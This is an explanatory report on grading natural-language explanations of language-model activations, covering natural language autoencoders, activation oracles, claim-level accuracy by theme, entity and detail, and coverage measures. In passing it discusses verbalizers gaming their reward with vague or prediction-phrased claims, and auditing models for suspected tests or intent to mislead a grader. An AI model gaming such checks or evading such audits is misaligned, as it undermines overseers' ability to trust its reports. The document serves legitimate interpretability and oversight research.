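# Grading natural-language explanations of AI activations: correct themes and invented details

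## What an activation explanation is and how it can be partly right

An activation explanation is an English description of something inside a language model, most often the long list of numbers the model computes at one point while processing a text. People cannot read these numbers directly, so several research groups have trained other language models to turn them into words. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used these descriptions in safety audits of new models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that tools for inspecting a model's internal state have become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. His example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning.

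These descriptions are often right about the subject of a text and wrong about its particulars. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The source text (the words the model had read so far) is about a performer whose stage name is Jonn Hart and whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation, from a tool built for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, fairly describes the final clause as giving a man's actual full name. But it gives that name as "Kristopher Ellis", then his real last name as "Scott Gellell", and then his full name as "Tracy Ellzell". None of these names appears in the source text, and they cannot all be the same man's real name. The last two end somewhat like "Grizzell", so those inventions may partly reflect the original spelling.

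### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a rare word such as "photoperiodism" may take up several. For each token the model starts with a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list twice. Its attention module adds information from the tokens read so far, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then adds the result of a calculation on that one token's list. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the list after layer $\ell$ as

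$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list after the attention step. The activation at layer $\ell$ is this running total, $h_\ell$, for one token.

Information flows only forwards through the text, so an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. An explanation can therefore be checked against the text up to that token. In the Jonn Hart case, the model had already read the name Grizzell, but this activation may not have held the name, since a model need not keep every word it has read in every later activation.

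An activation can also contain information that isn't in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Explanations of the activation at the line break already contained "rabbit", the word the model then used to end the second line. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's own activation along the difference between them. This changed the ending as intended about half of the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". A word can therefore be absent from the source text and still correctly describe the activation, which complicates any grading that relies on the text alone.

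### Descriptions of neurons and descriptions of single activations

An English description of a neuron or a feature summarises its behaviour over many texts. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP, with a single value at each token. A feature is a pattern in the activation, often a direction in the space of possible activations, that corresponds to a concept. Tools called sparse autoencoders extract thousands of features. To label a neuron or a feature, a person or a language model looks at the passages where its value is highest and writes down what they have in common. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to do this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model.

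Labels of this sort can be partly right in that they generally describe what activates a neuron but not what effect it then has. OpenAI points out that a neuron that responds to full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" a more likely next word, whether the text is about the Gospel writer or about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Yet the name is missing from the neuron's automated label, which covers only the inputs that activate it. Recent results for neurons look more promising. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

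An explanation of a single activation is meant to describe what the model encoded at one token of one text, and only that determines whether it is right. A feature label such as "a person's real name" could be correct for the Jonn Hart sentence without giving any name that might be wrong. An explanation of the whole activation has to cover everything the activation encodes, including the particular name, and made-up names and quotations arise mostly in explanations of this kind.

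### How a natural language autoencoder works

The tool in the Jonn Hart example is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a design that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a compact code and rebuilds the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is a passage of English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, describes an NLA as three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into an explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation.

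The verbalizer's fixed prompt contains a placeholder and an instruction to write a description in four or five snippets. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer then generates text as usual. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model without the layers after $\ell$. It processes the explanation inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with a constant term converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Neither model receives the source text.

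In this original form, an NLA takes the activation from one token at one layer. For the Claude models in the main evaluations, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes newer versions that take activations from several layers and token positions, and reports extensions that reduce the number of false claims.

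The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model and are first trained on summaries written by another model. Without this training, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token before the cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

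The instructions for those summaries largely explain the form of NLA explanations. Opus 4.5 was asked for the four or five features that a language model would rely on most to predict the next words, and was invited to include examples from the text. One passage of Korean court history breaks off in the middle of the title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. Its summary mentions that the title needs completing, identifies the style of a formal historical chronicle, and quotes section headings from the passage. Opus 4.5 could copy those headings from the text, but the verbalizer has to produce the same mixture of theme and quotation from the activation alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the instructions are deliberately leading and introduce biases that they did not study carefully.

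Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer generates explanations, for the open models a group of them for each activation, and the reconstructor converts each one into an estimated activation. The closer the estimate comes to the original, the higher the reward, and each update makes well-rewarded explanations more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. Both parts minimise the reconstruction error

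$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right],$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ an explanation drawn from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ the reconstructor's estimate. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists. The reward for a single explanation is the squared distance with a minus sign, $-\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$. In the released NLAs, as Lek and colleagues set out, both the activation and the estimate have length 1. The squared distance then equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, with $\theta$ the angle between them, so the reward depends only on whether the estimate has the right direction. A further penalty, on how far the verbalizer's choice of words drifts from what it learned from the summaries, helps to keep the explanations in readable English.

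The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.8 and the reconstructor got this down to 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75. Training on summaries typically brings an NLA to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning brought the NLAs for three Claude models to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

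These formulas compare lists of numbers, and no step of the reinforcement learning checks whether a sentence is true of the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require readable language either. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A sentence can contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still describe it wrongly. In the Jonn Hart case, the reconstructor might need little more than an indication that a clause giving someone's real name has just ended, perhaps with a surname of a certain shape. Three wrong names could convey that about as well as the right one.

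### Answers to questions: LatentQA and activation oracles

Other verbalizers answer questions. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language, and trained a model for it on activations paired with questions and answers. The researchers know the answers because they control what the target model reads. In an example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, the target model reads an instruction to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The correct answer to a question about how the assistant crafts its responses mentions a sense of self-assured victory. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to about a million examples and called the resulting models activation oracles. It added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is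 positive, and trained the oracles to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations they receive.

Training of this kind penalises wrong answers, but only on questions that researchers can already answer. An NLA can be trained without such answers, and its user does not have to guess in advance what to ask. An oracle can also guess from the wording of the question. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is a Russian speaker, an oracle can give a plausible reply without using the activation, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian has had no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to unprompted descriptions. In their trials with oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by as much as 10% in either direction, and one oracle, on a query about bypassing electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names. They think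 their minimal training recipe probably made both faults worse.

Even a correct answer about the surrounding text may reveal nothing further about what the target model was doing with that text. The oracle may have rebuilt the text from the activation and then answered from the rebuilt version. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this confound as one reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

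### The grading question

An explanation can be partly right and partly wrong. The explanation for the couplet contained "rabbit", which the steering test supported, but it also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic now uses that line as an example of the tool's errors. Lek and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the assertions from four released NLAs conflicted with the source text or had no support in it. Anthropic advises reading NLA explanations for their themes and seeking independent evidence before fully trusting a finding.

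The Jonn Hart explanation would get zero out of three from a grader who counted correct names, but it would pass if the grader asked only whether a reader learns what the clause was doing. It might also get a good score from the reconstructor, for reasons unrelated to either judgement. These differences leave open what grade an explanation deserves when its subject is right but its details are invented.

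## Splitting an explanation into claims and sorting them by specificity

An explanation can get the subject right but invent the details, so one way to grade it is to split it into claims, sort them by how specific they are, check each one against the source text, and report separate success rates for themes, entities and details. This method comes from research on fact-checking long texts written by language models, and it needs some changes to work on explanations of activations.

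### Claim-level scoring of biographies and long answers

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial language models for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check them against Wikipedia. They graded each piece of information separately rather than whole sentences, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces on average and about 40% of them mixed true and false ones. Annotators may disagree about what a label such as "partly supported" means for a mixed sentence. Requiring every piece to be right would give a mostly accurate biography the same score of zero as a mostly invented one.

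Min and colleagues therefore broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and gave every fact a yes-or-no label. The score of a biography $y$ is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen reference source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

where $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of facts. ChatGPT scored 58%. The formula gives every fact the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, also lists. For biographies this is fairly reasonable, since they consist almost entirely of specific facts.

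Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction. Their version extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that the evidence supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8%, and was inconclusive for the rest. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" group. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the grader.

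### The procedure for activation explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded explanations from their Opus 4.6 NLA in a similar way. The judge, the language model that extracts and grades claims, was Claude Haiku 4.5. It assigned each claim to one of three levels of specificity. A theme claim concerns subject, genre, tone or situation, for example that a passage is about historical records of the Joseon dynasty. An entity claim is that a particular person, place, work or organisation is present, such as a Korean historical figure named Jungjong. A detail claim concerns an exact phrase, number, quotation, example or event.

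Each claim then receives a verdict. Lek and colleagues, who adapted FActScore and VeriScore for NLAs, use three: supported if the source text states or entails the claim, contradicted if the text is incompatible with it, and unsupported if neither holds. Their judge must quote the exact evidence for every "supported" or "contradicted" verdict, so a person can check it quickly. Theme, entity and detail accuracy are each the fraction of graded claims at that level that are supported.

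An explanation published by Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, can serve as a short exercise. The source text recommends a training method called Manual Resistance after a session on an exercise machine, and it breaks off in the middle of a word, at "a manual exer". The explanation describes marketing for resistance-training equipment in programmes for elderly or disabled people. It quotes a sentence that ends in "a lengthy exer" and notes that the last fragment is "exer". A grader could extract five claims from this:

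- The text is about exercise (theme, supported).
- It concerns resistance training (theme, supported).
- The programmes are for elderly or disabled people (theme, unsupported).
- The text contains the quoted sentence (detail, unsupported).
- The text ends with "exer" (detail, supported).

Theme accuracy is two out of three, and detail accuracy is one out of two. Entity accuracy is undefined because this list contains no entity claims. With so few claims, changing one verdict would move theme accuracy by 33 percentage points, so it is better to pool the claims from many explanations before calculating accuracy. FActScore instead averages the scores of individual biographies, which works because a typical biography contains dozens of facts.

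A grader can assign a claim's level from its wording, without seeing the source text. This is a sensible precaution because a judge who knows that a claim is false may be more inclined to call it a detail. The right level is not always obvious. For example, "Historical records of the Joseon dynasty" contains a proper name but still describes what the passage is about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes miscategorised claims, and each mistake affects two of the three rates.

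### What changes when the thing described is an activation

Claims about the text behind an activation are in one respect easier to grade than claims about people. Many true facts about people are missing from Wikipedia and search results, which is largely why so many claims in VeriScore's human study were inconclusive. For an activation, the grader has all the text the model had processed up to that token, so if an explanation quotes a phrase that isn't there, the claim that the text contains it is false.

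A correct description of the activation may mention something that is not in the text, as with "rabbit" in the couplet. The activation may also contain facts from the model's training that the text only hints at. For example, a passage about a royal purge in 1519 could evoke the king's name without stating it, and an explanation that correctly reported the name would be marked "unsupported". The text can also support a claim that is wrong about the activation. A verbalizer that detects Korean court history can guess that the text mentions a king, and the text may confirm this even if the activation contained nothing about a king.

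*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates truths about the input, truths about the hidden state, and truths about the whole process inside the model, such as what it plans. An outside observer who reads the conversation can check only the truths about the input. Claim-level accuracy measures this kind of truth, so a theme accuracy of 64% would mean that 64% of the theme claims fit the text.

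Equal weights are also harder to defend for activation explanations, because the claims in a single explanation can differ in how often they are right and how a reader can use them. For example, one NLA explanation may identify a genre, name a historical figure and quote a section heading.

### Two explanations with the same pooled score

Suppose explanations A and B each make two claims about themes, three about entities and five about details. The source text supports four of the ten claims in each explanation.

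| | Theme claims | Entity claims | Detail claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| B | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

FActScore's formula gives both explanations 40%. A reader of A learns what the text is about but would be misled by most of the quotations and examples. A reader of B gets the subject wrong but learns three correct details. Someone choosing which of a thousand transcripts to open would prefer A, while someone looking for a particular phrase might do better with B.

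Descriptions like B do exist. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write deliberately false descriptions of texts, then trained an NLA on them. Claude still quoted the end of the text correctly almost every time. For example, its description of an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop falsely traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages but correctly gave "wheat" as the final word.

### How the mix of claims changes a pooled score

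A and B make the same number of claims at each level. Real explanations differ in this respect, and a pooled score then depends partly on what kinds of claims an explanation contains. If $w_T$, $w_E$ and $w_D$ are the shares of theme, entity and detail claims, and $a_T$, $a_E$ and $a_D$ the accuracies at those levels, then

$$\text{pooled accuracy} = w_T a_T + w_E a_E + w_D a_D.$$

Take accuracies of 64%, 28% and 24%, the figures that Zhang and Turner quote for the Opus 4.6 NLA. If 20% of the claims concern themes, 30% entities and 50% details, pooled accuracy is

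$$0.2 \times 64 + 0.3 \times 28 + 0.5 \times 24 = 33.2\%.$$

With a mix of 60%, 20% and 20%, it is

$$0.6 \times 64 + 0.2 \times 28 + 0.2 \times 24 = 48.8\%.$$

The score rose by 15.6 points, although no kind of claim became more reliable. The same change would occur if the verbalizer gave fewer examples or if the judge split descriptions of genre into smaller pieces.

A tool can be more accurate at every level and still have a lower pooled accuracy. If a second NLA has accuracies of 70%, 34% and 30%, six points higher at each level, but its claims follow the mix with many details, its pooled accuracy is 39.2%. The weaker tool, which mostly describes themes, has a pooled accuracy of 48.8%. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

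The same problem affects comparisons during training. Lek and colleagues report assertion risk, the share of graded claims that are contradicted or unsupported, which is 100% minus pooled accuracy. When assertion risk rises, the verbalizer may have become less accurate, or it may be making more detail claims while its accuracy at each level stays the same. Publishing the number of claims at each level beside the rates would let readers tell which happened.

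### Accuracy needs coverage beside it

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted on March 9, 2002. A verbalizer might produce only "an award ceremony was held", which is 100% accurate but leaves out nearly everything in the sentence.

Denamganaï points out that anything that follows from a true account of an activation is also true of it, so there are always true but nearly empty explanations, such as "the model is processing text". A verbalizer rewarded only for truth could therefore earn its reward without being informative. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem when they used a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout training. With extended training, the explanations became "vague and hedgy". Bazzani and Mossing now add this reward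 only for a final phase of 50 training iterations.

Coverage is how much of what could have been reported the explanation does report. VeriScore includes a simple version of it. If a response contains $S$ supported claims out of $n$, and $K$ is the number of claims expected of a full response, then

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

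$P$ measures accuracy and $R$ measures coverage. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low and zero if $S$ is zero. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the responses they were comparing. If $K$ were 10, "an award ceremony was held" would have an accuracy of 1, a coverage of 0.1 and a final score of about 0.18. The measure's weakness is that it only counts claims, so ten true but generic claims would get a perfect score.

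Denamganaï proposes a measure of how much a claim rules out. If $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations of which the claim $c$ is true, its informativeness is

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c).$$

A claim that is true of every activation scores zero. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that is true of one activation in ten scores 3.3 bits, and a claim that is true of one in a thousand scores about 10 bits. The scores of independent claims add. In practice, a grader would have to estimate $\mu(c)$ by testing each claim on a large sample of activations, which takes a lot of computation.

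Zhao and colleagues measure coverage with two questions about each source text, one about its gist and one about a detail, such as an awards ceremony's number in its series. A separate model tries to answer from the verbalizer's output alone, and a judge compares the answer with the source text. A vague output doesn't give the model enough information to answer the detail question.

None of these methods measures how much of an activation's content an explanation covers, because nobody has a complete list of what an activation encodes. If an explanation omits Carl Reiner, the verbalizer may be poor, or the activation may no longer encode his name.

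Looking at accuracy and coverage together also shows whether a tool omits details or invents them. Zhao and colleagues tested several verbalizers on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. When asked for the patient's name, three question-answering verbalizers were right in 1–9% of cases and invented a name in 87–99%. Their own tool, which turns the activation into text and then has another model answer from that text, was right in 3% of cases, invented a name in 10%, and gave no name in the rest. All four tools had very poor coverage of names, but the fourth invented far fewer.

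### Overlap of names and numbers, and the share of false words

Anchor F1 is a cheaper check that needs no judge. Zhao and colleagues extract the proper nouns and numbers, which they call anchors, from the source text and from the verbalizer's output. They convert them to lower case and remove duplicates. If $A$ is the set from the source and $\hat{A}$ the set from the output, then

$$\text{anchor F1} = \frac{2\,|A \cap \hat{A}|}{|A| + |\hat{A}|}.$$

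In the paper's example, the source contains Alice, Paris and 2024, and the output contains Alice and London. One anchor matches, so the score is $2/(3+2) = 0.4$. The two missing anchors and the invented London all lower the score. Anchor recall, $|A \cap \hat{A}|/|A|$, would be one-third, and invented anchors don't affect it.

"An award ceremony was held" has an anchor F1 of zero because it contains no names or numbers. The Jonn Hart explanation would also score zero, despite its correct theme. A high score does not guarantee truth, since an explanation that said Carl Reiner won an award would get full credit for his name even if he did not win it. The matching is also exact, so "nine" does not match "9".

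One of Zhao and colleagues' training experiments illustrates why names need their own measure. A reward based only on gist questions raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.363 and the score on detail questions from 0.335 to 0.422, but anchor F1 fell from 0.232 to 0.201. Anchor F1 therefore can't replace detail accuracy, because a detail question may ask about an action or a relation rather than a name or number.

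Claim counts also don't measure how much of an explanation's text is false, since a long invented quotation and a wrong surname each count as one claim. Lek and colleagues also report the share of an explanation's tokens that fall within contradicted or unsupported claims, counting a token once even if it falls within two such claims. In the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B, 83% of the graded claims were contradicted or unsupported, and these claims covered 68% of the tokens. In an NLA that Lek and colleagues trained themselves for the same model, the share of such claims was only slightly lower, at 78%, but the share of tokens was much lower, at 44%.

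### Hard cases

#### A wrong king of the right dynasty

An explanation may name a Joseon king whom the passage never mentions. That claim is unsupported, or contradicted if the passage identifies a different king. It is still a near miss, and graders differ in how they score near misses. Zhao and colleagues give zero for a wrong value of the right type in their main evaluation, but 1 point out of 4 for a wrong clinical complaint or finding of the requested type. Zhang and Turner told their judge to be lenient with partial credit and to use decimals. With partial credit, an explanation with many near misses could score as well as one with a few exact matches.

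Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by recording relatedness separately from the verdict. One explanation from their NLA included the claim that a text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text was about Korean historical records but did not include that work. The claim is false but closely related to the text, and both facts are worth recording. If the explanation also identifies the dynasty, that is a theme claim and gets separate credit.

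#### A paraphrase in quotation marks

Quotation marks imply that the exact words appear in the text. If a source reads "the meeting moved to Tuesday" and the explanation quotes it as "they rescheduled for Tuesday", the explanation makes two detail claims. The claim that the source contains those words is false, but the text supports the claim that a meeting was moved to Tuesday. Extracting both claims lets a grader reject the quotation and still credit the event. It can also keep an auditor from searching the transcript for words that are not there.

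#### A guess about the next words

NLA explanations contain many predictions, a pattern that comes from the summaries used at the start of training. In the explanation of the exercise text, one prediction is that "exer" will continue as "exercise routine". The source text ends before this point, so the prediction cannot be checked against it. Lek and colleagues mark predictions as not assessed and leave them out of the calculation.

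A grader could test predictions about upcoming text by checking how the target model continues the text. The document's real continuation is a weaker test, since the model may have predicted something else. If the score excludes predictions, the grader should report how many were excluded beside it. Otherwise a verbalizer could improve its accuracy by rephrasing doubtful assertions as predictions.

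#### A claim about what the model is thinking

The source text cannot confirm that a model suspects a test or intends to mislead a grader. Lek and colleagues exclude such claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues restrict their accuracy results to claims about the input. Many sentences combine a checkable claim about the input with an uncheckable one about the model. In "The model notices that the user asked for an odd number," the source text can confirm the user's request, but that is not evidence that the model noticed it.

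#### A theme so broad that it fits any text

"The text conveys information" is a supported theme claim for almost any document, so a few claims like it in every explanation would inflate theme accuracy. Song and colleagues mention a similar case in which an earlier scoring tool extracted the claim that the play *All My Sons* "has key themes".

The remedy is to test an explanation against other texts. Lek and colleagues pair each text with a closely related one that gives a different answer to some question, as with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answers the question about the first text twice, once with that text's explanation and once with the other's. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the judge gives the correct answer. If those probabilities are 0.8 with the right explanation and 0.2 with the wrong one, the score is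 $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. If both explanations convey only that someone lent a book, the score is zero.

#### One false sentence that yields three claims

The number of claims in a sentence depends on the extractor. Song and colleagues show how the earlier tool derived four overlapping claims about one building: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Suppose a judge splits one of the false detail claims in explanation A into three. Explanation A now has four supported claims out of twelve, so its pooled accuracy falls from 40% to 33% and its detail accuracy from 20% to 14%, even though its text is unchanged.

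Claims can also depend on one another. If an explanation invents a king and then gives the year of his coronation, the second error follows from the first. FActScore's annotators gave a separate label, "irrelevant", to facts that depended on an earlier false one, but these facts still lowered the score. A grader can limit these effects by merging overlapping claims and using the same extractor for every tool being compared. The share of false tokens is less sensitive to how the explanation is split, because it counts each token only once.

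### The case for a single score

A researcher choosing among a dozen versions of a verbalizer needs to rank them, and separate rates may not produce a ranking. Training also requires a single number. Zhao and colleagues combine their gist, detail and anchor scores with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 to decide which of two outputs the verbalizer should learn to prefer. A pooled score is also less noisy because it rests on more claims than any of its parts, and it does not change when a judge confuses an entity with a detail.

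These are good reasons to calculate a single score, but the score should use fixed weights. Demographers compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations by applying each country's age-specific rates to one standard population. A grader can likewise apply each tool's accuracy at the three levels of specificity to one standard mix of claims. Two tools with the same accuracy at every level then receive the same score, however many details each gives.

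The choice of weights can decide which explanation ranks higher. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20% for themes, entities and details, explanation A scores 70.7% and B 18.7%. With weights of 10%, 20% and 70%, A scores 30.7% and B 48.7%. The right weights depend on how the reader will use the explanation, and researchers who publish a tool cannot know this for every user. If they publish the three accuracies and the number of claims behind each, users can calculate a score with their own weights, which they could not do from a single published score.

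## Measured accuracy of themes and of details

Two studies from 2026 measured how often activation explanations get themes and details right, and their results appear to conflict. Anthropic's analysis of its Opus 4.6 NLA found that theme claims were more than twice as likely to be true as detail claims. Zhao and colleagues asked several other verbalizers questions and found that answers about details scored about as well as answers about the gist, and often better. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what each study counted as a theme or a detail.

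### Claims made by the Opus 4.6 NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on documents like those used to train language models, such as a text about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that the documents supported about 64% of the NLA's theme claims, 28% of its entity claims and 24% of its detail claims.

Accuracy drops by 36 percentage points from themes to entities. Entities and exact details differ by only four points, so a named person deserves hardly more trust than a quotation. If Haiku 4.5's occasional errors in categorizing claims were random, they would make the measured gap between themes and the other levels smaller than the real one. But Haiku also judged whether each claim was true, and if it tended to classify false claims as details, that would exaggerate the gap.

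Most of the false claims were at least somewhat related to the text, such as one that named the wrong king of the right Korean dynasty. Such an error still identifies the right country and period, but it adds little to a correct theme claim. A verbalizer that had detected only "Korean dynasty" could name a king from its general knowledge, and a wrong name would still be related to the text.

### Repeated claims and deleted claims

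Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones without the source text. They ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim from the final token's explanation also appeared in the earlier tokens' explanations. True claims recurred more often than false ones.

Claims that recur are more often true, plausibly because the verbalizer samples its words at random from a probability distribution. If the activation contains only "a man's real name", each sample may produce a different name. But themes also recur more easily than details, because a text rarely changes its subject within ten tokens, and themes are more often true anyway, so some of the benefit of recurrence may just reflect this difference. Comparing repeated with unrepeated claims at the same level of specificity would show how much recurrence adds. Recurrence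 also can't expose an error that all ten activations make likely, such as the name of a famous king in a text about his dynasty.

In the other test, the researchers deleted one claim from an explanation, used the reconstructor to convert the shortened text back into an activation, and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, the error grew more when the deleted claim was true than when it was false. Among false claims, it grew more when the claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. Both trends were noisy in individual transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

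Denamganaï found something similar with a released NLA. Its reconstructor ranked the original account above an alternative with one false claim only 60.2% of the time (n = 35, standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50% by chance.

The reconstructor can depend heavily on false names. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a forum post about an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, reports that the input did not support about 90% of the NLA's names, numbers and quotations. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind in 400 explanations, for example changing "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment", lowered the fraction of variance explained by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072.

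This is compatible with the deletion results, since a replacement removes one clue and adds a misleading one. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's own explanations, so it can learn which activations usually go with an invented name. A claim can therefore be false even when it is grounded, meaning that altering it makes the reconstruction measurably worse.

### Answering questions from a reconstructed text

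Zhao and colleagues' tool, AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization), uses two models to answer questions from an activation. The first, called the inverter, tries to reproduce the source text from the activation at the text's last token. The second answers questions using the reproduced text. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reproduced text contained the information.

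The inverter first learns by ordinary supervised training on texts and their activations. It then generates eight candidate texts for each activation, and a reward function scores them. Direct preference optimization makes the best candidate more likely relative to the worst. Zhao and colleagues repeated this for up to six rounds and chose the round that did best on separate validation data.

The test set had 1,560 texts of at most 64 tokens, divided equally among Wikipedia, news, scientific papers, emotional writing such as tweets, requests to chatbots, and instructions to adopt a persona or behaviour. Each text had one question about its gist and one about a detail. Qwen3-32B graded each answer from 0 to 4 using the source text and the question, and the researchers divided the grade by 4. An average score of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the answers were perfect and the rest scored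 0, or that every answer was half right.

For activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main results were:

| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.346 | 0.433 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.625 | 0.623 |

The Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV) is an earlier question-answering tool from the same group. Both AVPO rows use the small model Qwen3-4B as the inverter. Every method except the fully trained AVPO scored higher on details than on gist. The pattern was the same for activations from a larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, where the oracle scored 0.450 on gist and 0.542 on detail, and the best version of AVPO scored 0.637 and 0.640. Zhao and colleagues did not include an NLA in the comparison.

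AVPO's lead over the other methods should be treated with some caution, because the same judge, Qwen3-32B, supplied the training rewards and graded the test. AVPO may partly have learned to write what that judge scores highly. After four rounds, 37% of its outputs were also so repetitive that at least half of their four-token sequences were repeats. On the other hand, refusals counted as zero, which lowered AVPO's score more than the oracle's. The answering model declined about 11% of the questions when given AVPO's texts, while the oracle nearly always answered.

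These scores also don't show whether a tool invents details or leaves them out. The judge gave zero for a wrong name, a vague answer or a refusal, and the answering model was instructed to give its best guess whenever the text was unclear. The detail score therefore mainly measures coverage, and measuring invention required a separate test.

### Patients' names

That test used the 250 summaries of patient notes, which cover ten fictitious patients. A summary typically gives the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one further finding, such as a medication or another symptom. Simple rules checked the names, ages and sexes, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the complaints and findings from 0 to 1. These results therefore do not depend on the judge used to train AVPO.

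| Method | Name correct | Name invented | Age within 2 years | Sex correct | Complaint | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
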